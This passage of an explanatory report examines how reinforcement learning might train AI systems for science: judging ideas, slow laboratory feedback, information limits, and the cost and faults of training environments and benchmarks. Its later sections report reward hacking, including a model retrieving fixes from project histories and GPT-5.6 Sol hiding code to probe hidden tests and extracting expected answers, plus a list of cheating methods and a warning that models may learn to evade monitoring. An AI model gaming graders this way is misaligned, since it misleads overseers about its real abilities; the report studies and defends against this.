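A panel of three language models compared the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas with the original model's, without anyone carrying them out, and preferred the trained model's 81.5% of the time. Most of this improvement didn't depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues used a predictor that had never trained on citation data as the judge, the trained model's ideas still won 73.0% of the time.

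Citations are a questionable measure of a good idea. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) object that citations reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories more than the quality of research. Tong and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing papers linked to the same professor in one test and papers on similar topics in another. Training still improved their predictor on both tests, though they acknowledge that such controls can't remove every bias in citations.

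*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) scores a proposal by how closely it resembles papers published later, so a good idea that nobody pursued would score badly. The paper acknowledges that this rewards mainstream and incremental work.

Trehan and Chopra instead tested whether models would choose the same next step as a paper's authors. They used 19 machine-learning papers that appeared between December 2025 and February 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. Each question gives a project's goal and results and offers two directions, one that the authors recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. The researchers tested eight models on 80 such pairs, presenting each pair in both orders.

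Each model saw the 80 pairs in both orders. Individual models chose the authors' direction both times on 45.0–67.5% of pairs and the other direction both times on 15.0–36.2%. On the rest, their choice changed with the order. In a small pilot, people chose the authors' direction in 58 of 95 answers, but each person saw only one order, so this figure isn't comparable with the models'. The models often disagreed with the authors on the same pairs. On 24 pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the alternative, commonly favouring scaling a method up or applying it more widely.

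Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as the right answer, and they didn't train any models. But their data suggest a problem with using agreement with the authors as a reward. A program that always picked the direction closest in wording to the rest of the paper would agree with the authors on 80% of pairs, more than any of the eight models did. RL would probably teach a model this shortcut long before it taught the model any research taste.

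### What happened when people carried out the ideas

The best evidence on judging ideas before testing them comes from two Stanford studies, led by some of the researchers who later built the automated executor. In the first, experts rated research ideas from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from people, without knowing which were which. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent searched the literature, generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

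Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from that study, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the results blind. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
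|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower, but there were so few ideas that this difference could be chance. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the untested ideas had often assumed the method would work. Reviewers who saw results noticed weak baselines, high costs and methods that barely helped. Changes made during the projects explain little of the drop. The largest change replaced planned human evaluations with automatic ones in six of the AI's projects, and excluding those six didn't alter the conclusion.

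For RL, the fall in the average score matters less than whether the judge ranks the ideas correctly, because GRPO compares each idea with others from the same model. If every idea lost two points when someone tested it, the training signal would stay the same. But scores before and after testing correlated only weakly in most cases, for both human and AI ideas. For the AI's ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so a trainer who rewarded excitement would have favoured ideas that tended to score worse than the others after testing, although 24 ideas are too few to be sure of this.

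The study tested only one kind of judge on one kind of idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and every idea was a new way of prompting a language model. More importantly, Si and colleagues suggest training a judge on the results of past experiments instead of on opinions. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that models with no special training, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance at picking which of two ideas had worked better on a set of benchmarks, and trained a system for the task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on similar comparisons from public leaderboards. The verifier that Zou and colleagues trained on past code changes is the most encouraging case, because in a live system the ideas it rewarded succeeded about twice as often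 as experts' ideas.

The study is therefore stronger evidence against rewarding how promising an idea looks than against learning from papers in general. It casts the most doubt on results like Goel and colleagues'. Their experts judged that the trained model's plans would lead to better outcomes in 73% of comparisons, but they didn't see any outcomes. Replica is least affected, because its judge can examine an experiment that the agent has run.

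### Failures that nobody published

A judge trained on outcomes needs examples of failures, and researchers seldom publish them. Leaderboards help somewhat, because they show which of two methods did worse. But even the worse method was usually good enough to write up in a paper. A judge trained on these pairs learns to rank reasonable ideas but gets few examples of hopeless ones, which an untrained model may propose most often.

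Si and colleagues' study avoided this problem because every completed project produced a paper, whether or not the idea worked. Such a record is expensive. They paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for each project, and $50 for each of 181 reviews. That comes to about $120,000, before computing costs, for 43 results, whereas a single step of Faraday's training used 80 attempts.

Some published results are wrong, which creates a different problem for replication. If an agent honestly tests a false claim, its figure won't resemble the original or support the claim. A judge that applied Replica's five criteria literally would give the agent 0 on two of them and at most 0.6 overall. An agent that faked the figure and got caught might lose the marks for honesty and for the experiment, and also score 0.6. If the judge missed the fake, the agent could score 1.

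Falck and colleagues reply that they chose well-known, highly cited papers, which should contain few false claims. But they estimate that three large machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year, and acknowledge that this would require judges that can recognise when a result doesn't replicate. A similar problem arises in one of their own tests, for which they had Claude rewrite some papers to make new tasks. One rewritten paper claims that a correction step in Adam, a standard training algorithm, is unnecessary, although the original figure showed that training could become unstable without it. Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 rewritten tasks. The researchers cautiously take this as a sign that its skill extends to new research, but nobody had checked the judge on such tasks.

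### Outcomes that the model has already read

A model that remembers a paper can predict its result without judgement, and rewarding that would train recall. Falck and colleagues accept that models have read some of Replica's papers. They argue that this does little harm because the agent must still run the experiment, often at a scale nobody has published, and the judge inspects how it does so. Their argument is good, but familiarity probably still helps. Every agent did worse on more recent papers, and the researchers suggest this is partly because models had read less about them.

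Memorization is a bigger threat when the model must choose between two papers, since it has no experiment to run. Testing on papers newer than the model addresses this, and Tong and colleagues found that their predictor's gains persisted on such papers. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* also tests its system on unpublished projects. *Adversarial Fast-Moving Real-World Domains as Test Beds For Benchmarking AI Scientist Capabilities* uses new answers from outside science. The researchers had models propose design ideas for the 2026 Formula 1 cars, then compared the ideas with what the teams unveiled before the season. GPT-5.2 did best, producing 166 ideas over several runs that covered 10 of the teams' 40 innovations. The researchers conclude that models have more trouble choosing among ideas than producing them.

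Leaked outcomes are harder to avoid in training than in testing, because training needs far more examples. Trehan and Chopra started with 41 recent papers and ended up with 80 usable pairs, while Tong and colleagues trained on hundreds of thousands of older ones. Old papers can still be suitable for training if the skill then works on new ones, as it did for citations.

But it takes time to learn how important a new paper is. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as all the citations it can ever be expected to receive, and a paper from 2025 has had little time to collect any. They acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights went unexplained for almost a century, and the explanation is now in the training data of any model trained on science textbooks. So a trainer can seldom find outcomes that are both settled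 and new to the models.

### Rewarding what sounds scientific

Even with a sound record, a model can learn to raise its score from the judge without improving its work. Goel and colleagues found that the score from the frozen copy rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps the score from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping pace. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker judge's scores. The stronger judge also rated the plans as less economical over time, while the weaker one rated them as improving.

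Language models may also judge research by the wrong criteria. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that their reviews of papers concentrate on technical validity and give too little weight to novelty, compared with expert reviews. A model trained on such reviews could learn to write technically sound proposals for unoriginal research.

The simplest remedy is to check the training judge against a better one and stop training when the two disagree. Goel and colleagues did this, choosing the version from step 100, and human experts preferred its plans. But a company training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to check with. Goel and colleagues say it would have to use human experts instead, and in their study a single comparison of two models took 225 hours of expert time.

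A judge can also check evidence. Falck and colleagues let theirs rerun the agent's code. They suggest that judging the whole attempt afterwards may leave less room for reward hacking than a test fixed in advance, though they haven't shown that this holds as training scales up. Rerunning code works only if the agent had the resources to run the experiment, so it can't help a judge assess a plan for a medical trial.

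## How much can a model learn from slow experiments and long projects?

When no judge can assess a plan reliably, the trainer has to wait until someone carries it out. The result may take months, and a pass or fail gives the model very little to learn from.

### At most one bit per attempt

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail reward therefore carries at most one bit, and less if the result was predictable. For a model that succeeds with probability *p*, the average is

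$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Success rate | Bits per pass-or-fail result | Attempts needed for one bit | Bits from seeing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 | 10 |

The last column is −log₂ *p*, the information gained from seeing the answer to a task that has only one correct answer. It grows as the task gets harder, which is why imitation can teach a model tasks on which RL can hardly start, provided somebody already knows the answer.

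The formula doesn't depend on the length of the attempt, so a pass or fail on a month-long project carries no more information than a pass or fail on an arithmetic problem.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord concludes that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. He estimates that a model in pre-training learns up to 16 bits per token early on and about 3 bits later. An RL attempt of 10,000 tokens gives less than 0.0001 bits per token, and attempts at tasks that take a person an hour or more may run to a million tokens. Ord expects this to limit models' breadth more than their depth, so that they excel at what they practise but pick up fewer unplanned abilities.

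In a second essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that the returns to RL are also poor. To match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computing power while it answers, a developer typically needs 10,000 times more RL training. He bases this on charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more computing power at answer time raised scores from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL training raised them only from about 33% to 66%. RL looked cheap at first because companies spent little on it. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5.

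### Few bits, but useful ones

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) replies that the few bits RL provides are about success at the task, which is what the trainer wants. Most of the information in pre-training is about other things, such as wording that doesn't affect the outcome. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives a signal at every token, so it should work far better than RL if only the number of bits mattered, but in practice it works worse. RL can also produce large gains in as few as ten updates.

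However, the post accepts that RL can only move a model a short way from what it could already do. Developers therefore often start by training the model on text that resembles the desired behaviour, called "mid-training", until some of its attempts succeed. This is a serious limitation for discovery, because there are few records of how scientists made discoveries, including their wrong turns.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions Ord's figure of 10,000, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the computing axis of its chart and the slopes are based on only a few points. In one study at a much smaller scale, a better algorithm gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in computing. Epoch AI also estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5–10 each year. In January 2026,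 Kourabi and Patel reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that more RL was still producing major gains. This doesn't refute Ord, because he had expected that companies could afford about one more tenfold increase.

Ord's two essays are also less closely connected than they seem, because the shortage of information explains poor scaling only if it gets worse during training. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient than pre-training, it would need 10,000 times more computing to reach any given score, but each further tenfold increase would help just as much as in pre-training. The shortage can get worse, because models often write longer attempts as training goes on.

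Ord's count therefore correctly limits how much information a reward can contain, but it doesn't predict well how much a model will improve. His argument is stronger for laboratory science than for the mathematics and coding he had in mind, because cheaper computing doesn't speed up physical steps such as heating a sample in a furnace.

### From 18 days to 112 years

To see how the speed of experiments affects training time, suppose a training run has 1,000 updates, each using 64 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, for a total of 1,024,000 rollouts. If each rollout takes 25 minutes, like the pre-training experiments used to reward an ideator in an earlier section, 1,000 workers running continuously in parallel would need about 18 days.

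Now suppose each rollout requires one laboratory sample. The New York company Radical AI can make and characterise more than 25 alloys a day, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). At 25 a day, the same run would take about 112 years.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, and different assumptions change it enormously.

| Assumption | Samples | Time |
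|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, 25 samples a day | 1,024,000 | 112 years |
| 100 such laboratories | 1,024,000 | 1.1 years |
| One laboratory, 10 updates instead of 1,000 | 10,240 | 1.1 years |
| One laboratory, as many experiments as the ideator's pre-training run | 8,704 | 1 year |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison, because it uses the size of a real training run on research ideas. But that run improved the average idea and not the best one, so a year of laboratory work on this scale might not improve a model much.

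Adding laboratories helps only up to a point, because the model has to learn from one batch before it proposes the next. The figure for 100 laboratories assumes that every result comes back within about ten hours. However many laboratories there are, 1,000 updates take 2.7 years if each experiment takes a day, and 83 years if each takes a month.

A trainer could start new batches before old results arrive, or reuse results from earlier in the run. But *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* warns that RL on language models is very sensitive to stale data. Results from attempts by an older version of the model can stall training or make it collapse.

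Old results are more useful for building a simulator, which can then supply most of the rollouts. How well this works depends on how accurate the simulator is. Materials science has accurate simulators for many substances, but in the antibiotic work described earlier, most candidates with high predicted scores failed in the laboratory.

Future models might also need fewer trials. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) says there is little sign of this yet. He suspects that recent progress has come mostly from wider and better training data, not from learning more from each example.

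The best way to reduce the number of experiments may be to learn from more than the reward. Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) quotes the launch statement of Periodic Labs, where the company, which is building automated laboratories, says a single experiment can produce gigabytes of data. A model trained to predict those measurements would learn from all of them, even when the experiment failed. The one-bit limit applies only to the pass-or-fail score. The model would learn how materials behave, but it would still need to learn which experiment to run next.

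### What automated laboratories do now

The best-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots there that mix powders, heat them in furnaces and scan the products with X-rays overnight. An AI agent interprets each result and proposes the next experiment. The lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but people still decide what to investigate. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the lab alerts a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem remotely.

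New kinds of experiment are slower to arrange. *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports that a scientist and an engineer can take weeks to turn an idea into steps for the laboratory's robot. The laboratory's new software agent is meant to shorten this. Once the work is set up, automation allows 5 to 10 times more experiments than would be practical by hand. An automated laboratory can therefore supply many rollouts of a few kinds of task much more easily than a few rollouts of many kinds, but a trainer wants the many kinds if models learn only what they practise.

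The results can also be wrong. In 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. The journal later corrected the paper, Sisson writes, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. This case suggests that making a material does not definitively show whether a prediction was right, because somebody still has to work out what the laboratory made. The venture capital firm a16z was more optimistic when it invested in Periodic Labs. Its *Investing in Periodic Labs* says that "nature becomes the reinforcement learning environment" and that making a material does settle whether a prediction was right.

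When success is rare, even a small error rate can mean that most rewards go to failures. Suppose one proposed material in 1,000 works, and the test gives the wrong result 1% of the time. Among 100,000 proposals, the test would find about 99 real successes and 999 false ones, so 91% of the rewards would go to materials that don't work. Retesting every apparent success would raise the share of rewards going to materials that do work from 9% to 91%, and would add only about 1% to the number of tests. Retesting removes most random errors, but it doesn't help when the method of analysis misreads the same material in the same way each time.

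Experiments in biology and medicine are often even slower. The review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes their feedback as sparse, delayed and noisy, with each test settling only part of the question. Laboratories have confirmed several findings made by AI systems, but the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal".

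### Better recipes or better scientists

Most of what automated laboratories have achieved with AI is closed-loop optimisation, which improves a recipe or narrows down a set of hypotheses but need not change the model that designs the experiments.

The largest example is a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, described in *OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments* (Buntz, 2026). GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a fluorescent protein outside living cells. Software checked that the robots could carry out each design, the robots ran it, and GPT-5 analysed the data and planned the next round. People mostly prepared chemicals and loaded plates. After the robots had tested 36,000 different mixtures, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40%, to $422 per gram.

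This is impressive optimisation, and it took only six rounds over six months. GPT-5 could consult the earlier data, as a human chemist would. But Buntz describes no change to its weights, so a new copy of GPT-5 asked to improve a different protein would start with no experience from the first project.

A team at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that comes closer to testing explanations. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, the system searched about 60,000 known relationships in yeast biology for patterns and combined them with measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses. The researchers selected hypotheses about five amino acids, and the system designed the experiments. One finding was that a compound called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. People still did some of the physical work and set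 the limits of the research. The system used the evidence to refine its later questions, but this isn't the same as training a general model to ask better questions.

Some companies intend to train models on laboratory results. The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* describes plans by Periodic Labs and Radical AI to use the results of physical experiments as the reward for RL, which they hope will teach models scientific intuition. Lila Sciences, which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, is building similar laboratories, according to Rock-Torcivia.

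Periodic Labs has gone furthest in public. Its co-founder Liam Fedus previously led post-training, the stage that includes RL, at OpenAI. In 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese report on a recent interview, he argues that published data are not enough because two groups can do the same experiment and reach different conclusions, papers leave out important details, and almost nobody publishes failures. His company therefore records the hypothesis and procedure along with each result. It first tried having scientists wear cameras, but they disliked it, so it switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

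In mid-September 2026 Periodic Labs released its first model, Periodic Neon, which has about a trillion parameters. The company trained it further on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns, which show how a material's atoms are arranged. Periodic Labs says Neon beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at this, but the company built the benchmark and reported the result itself.

If the claim holds up, laboratory data can teach a model to read an instrument better. This is valuable, since Fedus says his scientists quickly had more data than they could understand. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning* (2026), conference workshop slides by Agarwal, who also works at Periodic Labs, likewise lists "intelligence" as a bottleneck alongside the number of experiments that laboratories can run. A model that reads diffraction patterns better could also make rewards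 for later training more accurate.

But reading a pattern is easier to grade than choosing what to make, and it is only one step of an investigation. No company appears to have published evidence that rewards from physical experiments made a general model better at choosing kinds of experiments it hadn't practised. Showing this would require training a model on, say, some families of materials, then giving it and a copy without that training the same number of samples to investigate another family.

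### Finding the step that mattered

In a long project, the model has to learn about thousands of decisions from one final score. GRPO gives them all the same credit. Suppose that checking the purity of a chemical raises a project's chance of success from 50% to 55%. A researcher would need about 1,560 projects with the check and 1,560 without to detect this effect from final outcomes alone, by the usual statistical standards. RL has to pick out the same small effect from equally noisy outcomes, although it doesn't test decisions one at a time.

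This is easier on a computer because the trainer can copy a half-finished project and continue it both ways many times. A laboratory can divide a powder into batches before heating it, but it can't undo the heating.

Another remedy is to reward each step. SciDisco, the system of hidden evidence graphs in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, does this for data analysis:

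1. The graph lists the pieces of evidence that the analysis must produce, such as a fitted model or a check for errors, and which must come before others.
2. After each turn, a verifier checks whether the agent's code and its output establish exactly one new piece of evidence whose prerequisites are complete.
3. If so, the agent earns an equal share of the total reward. With four pieces of evidence and a final submission, each is worth 0.2.
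4. The software subtracts the average reward that all attempts at the task earned on the same turn. The difference is the advantage for that turn.

Suppose two of eight attempts complete a piece of evidence on their third turn. The average reward for that turn is 0.05, so those two get an advantage of +0.15 and the other six get −0.05. The model can learn from these differences even if all eight attempts eventually fail, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would then teach it nothing.

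The researchers started with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and tested several versions on a set of data-science tasks called DataSciBench.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.4% |
| Imitation of verified analyses | 46.8% |
| Imitation, then ordinary GRPO | 49.5% |
| Imitation, then step-by-step rewards | 56.3% |

Step-by-step rewards added 9.5 points on top of imitation, while ordinary GRPO added 2.7. This is good evidence that step-by-step rewards help, although imitation contributed more than either. On DiscoveryBench, which asks for hypotheses based on scientific data, the final model scored 35.2%, up from 20.0% for the original and just above the 34.7% of the best open model tested. On DABStep, a test of business data analysis, it scored only 17.8%, while another specialised model scored 38.9%. The researchers suggest that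 their training tasks were too different from business analysis.

SciDisco also bases each turn's advantage only on evidence established in that turn, so a turn that prepares for a later success earns no credit. It counts against the model if other attempts made progress on the same turn. Because the graph describes a known analysis, an agent that found a better route would lose credit for leaving the expected one. The researchers acknowledge that progress through the graph is a proxy for scientific quality, and that they have not applied the method to wet laboratories.

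### Rewarding what an experiment reveals

A trainer can instead reward an experiment for reducing uncertainty, without deciding in advance which steps the agent should take. If *H* measures the uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, the reward is *H* before the experiment minus *H* afterwards. In the earlier puzzle with one contaminated sample among 32, the uncertainty starts at 5 bits. Testing a pool of 16 samples always removes one bit, while testing a single sample removes 0.2 bits on average. The agent could receive this reward after every test, before it names the contaminated sample.

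Like Lorup's oracle, this reward requires a list of hypotheses and their probabilities, which seldom exists outside a simulated world. The trainer could have the model supply the probabilities, but the model could then earn reward by overstating its initial uncertainty. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the question was worth asking.

Related methods avoid the list but have other limits. *IAPO* (2026) trains models to reason more briefly by estimating how much each token in their reasoning contributes to reaching the correct answer, so it requires a known answer. The start-up Induction Labs lets a model explore a computer terminal without a set task. The company says this model reached up to five times as many different states as one that followed a fixed policy (IBTimes UK, *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*). Such variety is useful for practice, but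 a laboratory could keep producing variety by mixing chemicals at random, and most of the results would teach a scientist nothing.

### Working up to a long project

A curriculum, which starts with short or easy tasks and moves on to harder ones, gives the model more information per attempt. Suppose a project has ten stages, the model gets each one right half the time, and one mistake ruins the project. The model then completes the project about once in 1,000 attempts, so the final result provides only 0.011 bits of information per attempt. Training on each stage separately would provide a full bit per attempt. Once the model gets each stage right 93% of the time, it completes the whole project 48% of the time, and the final result becomes informative too.

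Real stages are not independent in this way, since early choices affect later stages, and in Lorup's campaigns models also lost track of their own earlier findings. A curriculum therefore has to end with some complete projects, but it could need far fewer of them than training that starts with complete projects. This reduction matters most when each project takes months.

The trainer must also be able to grade a stage without knowing how the project will end. That is possible for cleaning data, calibrating an instrument or fitting a model, but much harder for choosing the question, which comes first and affects everything after it. A poor choice may look reasonable until the project is over, and it can take many centuries to recognize a good one, as it did with Aristarchus's.

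## How hard is it to build enough environments that models cannot cheat?

A model that can practise the stages of a project separately needs fewer complete projects, but somebody has to build a task and a grader for every stage. AI companies already buy many such tasks for coding and office work. Their experience gives some idea of what science tasks might cost and how often the graders would be wrong.

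### What companies pay for

The 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed for work published by early 2026 consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designer intended. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust against reward hacking. Interviewees also wanted the minimum pass rate of 2–3% described earlier, partly because a task that no model ever solves may be impossible. To rule that out, a second person has to solve the task without seeing the answer.

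| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 |
| An unusually complex coding task | up to $20,000 |
| A replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| An accurate replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Computing for training on one task | about $2,400 |

The last figure is an estimate by the start-up Mechanize. If it is right, training on a task usually costs more than the task itself, so a cheap task with a bad grader can waste more money on training than it saves.

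The main limit on building environments is quality control, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees. Experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and a vendor has to make sure that they aren't just having a language model write the tasks. Money does not seem to be the main limit. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which is small next to the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

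### Faulty graders in coding and mathematics

Graders should be easier to get right in coding than almost anywhere else, because many people can read the tests and a computer can run them quickly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each with hidden tests that a fix must pass. OpenAI released it in 2024, after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

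OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and serious faults turned up in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. One test, for example, imports a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of its 500 problems.

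OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. An independent audit of the whole set, reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The two results are roughly consistent, because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

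The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones, whether because the tests are weak, because it guesses unstated requirements, or because it has seen the answers.

Mathematics has had the same trouble. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the very hard problems in FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

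These are all benchmarks, but training tasks probably have at least as many faults, since trainers need far more of them and fewer outsiders see them. If 30% of tasks were useless, a company that spent $2,400 on computing for each task would waste an average of $720 per task. Paying five engineers $100 each per task to check them would cost $500 per task, which would save money if they caught at least 70% of the useless ones.

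Science tasks would be harder to check than coding tasks. Many thousands of engineers can read a Python test, but far fewer people could notice a wrong reference value in a task about ocean chemistry. Even though SWE-bench Verified was among the most widely used benchmarks in the industry, OpenAI took 18 months to publish these faults. Similarly, it was outside researchers who found that two DiscoverPhysics worlds required an answer no experiment could determine.

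AI can do some of this checking, as it did for FrontierMath, and OpenAI says that better models have made faults easier to find. This should work well when a model can derive the right answer or run the code. But a model can't work out that a published measurement came from a contaminated sample if the record contains no sign of it.

### Ways to score without doing the work

Even a grader that marks every honest attempt correctly can fail when a model looks for ways around it. The common kinds of cheating are:

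- Looking up the answer, for example in later versions of the code or on the web.
- Reading or altering the grader, its tests or the recorded score.
- Exploiting a gap between the score and the goal, as when models lowered their validation loss by letting the network see the words it was supposed to predict.
- Getting forbidden help, for instance from another model.

Models can achieve a large share of their apparent successes by looking up the answers. The ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, gives second-hand figures from an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor examined how Claude Opus 4.8 reached its answers and found that the model had retrieved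 the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The score fell by only 14 points, although retrieved fixes had contributed about 55, so the model could still pass most of those tasks without looking up the fix. It may have remembered some answers, though. Cheating that looks fairly harmless in a benchmark could do more harm in RL, because the grader would reward the model as much for retrieving a fix as for working one out, and the model would get less practice at working them out.

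In June, METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated during an evaluation (METR, 2026). METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

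| How METR counts attempts that cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

The estimate varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on the rule. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

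A grader that misses the cheating counts every such attempt as a success, as in the last row. Barber and Denain reported that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year, but METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR warns that further training could teach models to evade monitoring, so penalising the cheating that a monitor catches might not solve the problem.

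### Sealing off the evaluator

Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026), in *EurekAgent*, describe a system that tries to prevent cheating through the design of the environment instead of through instructions. It doesn't train a model. It runs existing coding agents on research problems that have a numerical score. One agent proposes several approaches, others develop them in parallel, and the cycle repeats. The main defences are:

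- The evaluation code and any test data stay outside the agents' workspace. An agent submits a solution to a grading service and receives only the result.
- The system itself records the official scores, and agents can't edit those files.
- Agents that work in the same round can't see one another's solutions, though they can study those from earlier rounds.
- Each run has limits on time and cost, and the system keeps full transcripts that people can inspect.

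Under these restrictions, agents using the open model GLM-5.1 still lowered the best known bound for the Erdős problem from TTT-Discover's 0.380876 to 0.380870. But Xin and colleagues did not run the system without its defences, so their results don't show how much cheating the defences prevented.

Hiding the evaluator doesn't help if its checks are too loose. In another of their problems, the agents had to fit 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of the radii. The evaluator allowed overlaps of up to one millionth, so enlarging every radius in a valid arrangement by half a millionth would add 0.000013 to the sum without improving the arrangement. EurekAgent beat the previous record by the same amount, from 2.635986 to 2.635999. The earlier record had the same tolerance, so the comparison may be fair and the agents may have found a better arrangement, but the score alone can't show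 whether they did.

Agents can also learn about hidden tests by submitting many solutions and watching the score. A trainer can guard against this by keeping a second set of tests whose scores the agent never sees, like the blind evaluations that He and colleagues used.

EurekAgent lets its agents search the web, which is reasonable for open problems because nobody has published a better answer. Web search would be a serious leak in a task made from a published paper. Trainers may prefer to audit how each attempt reached its answer, as Cursor did, rather than block the web.

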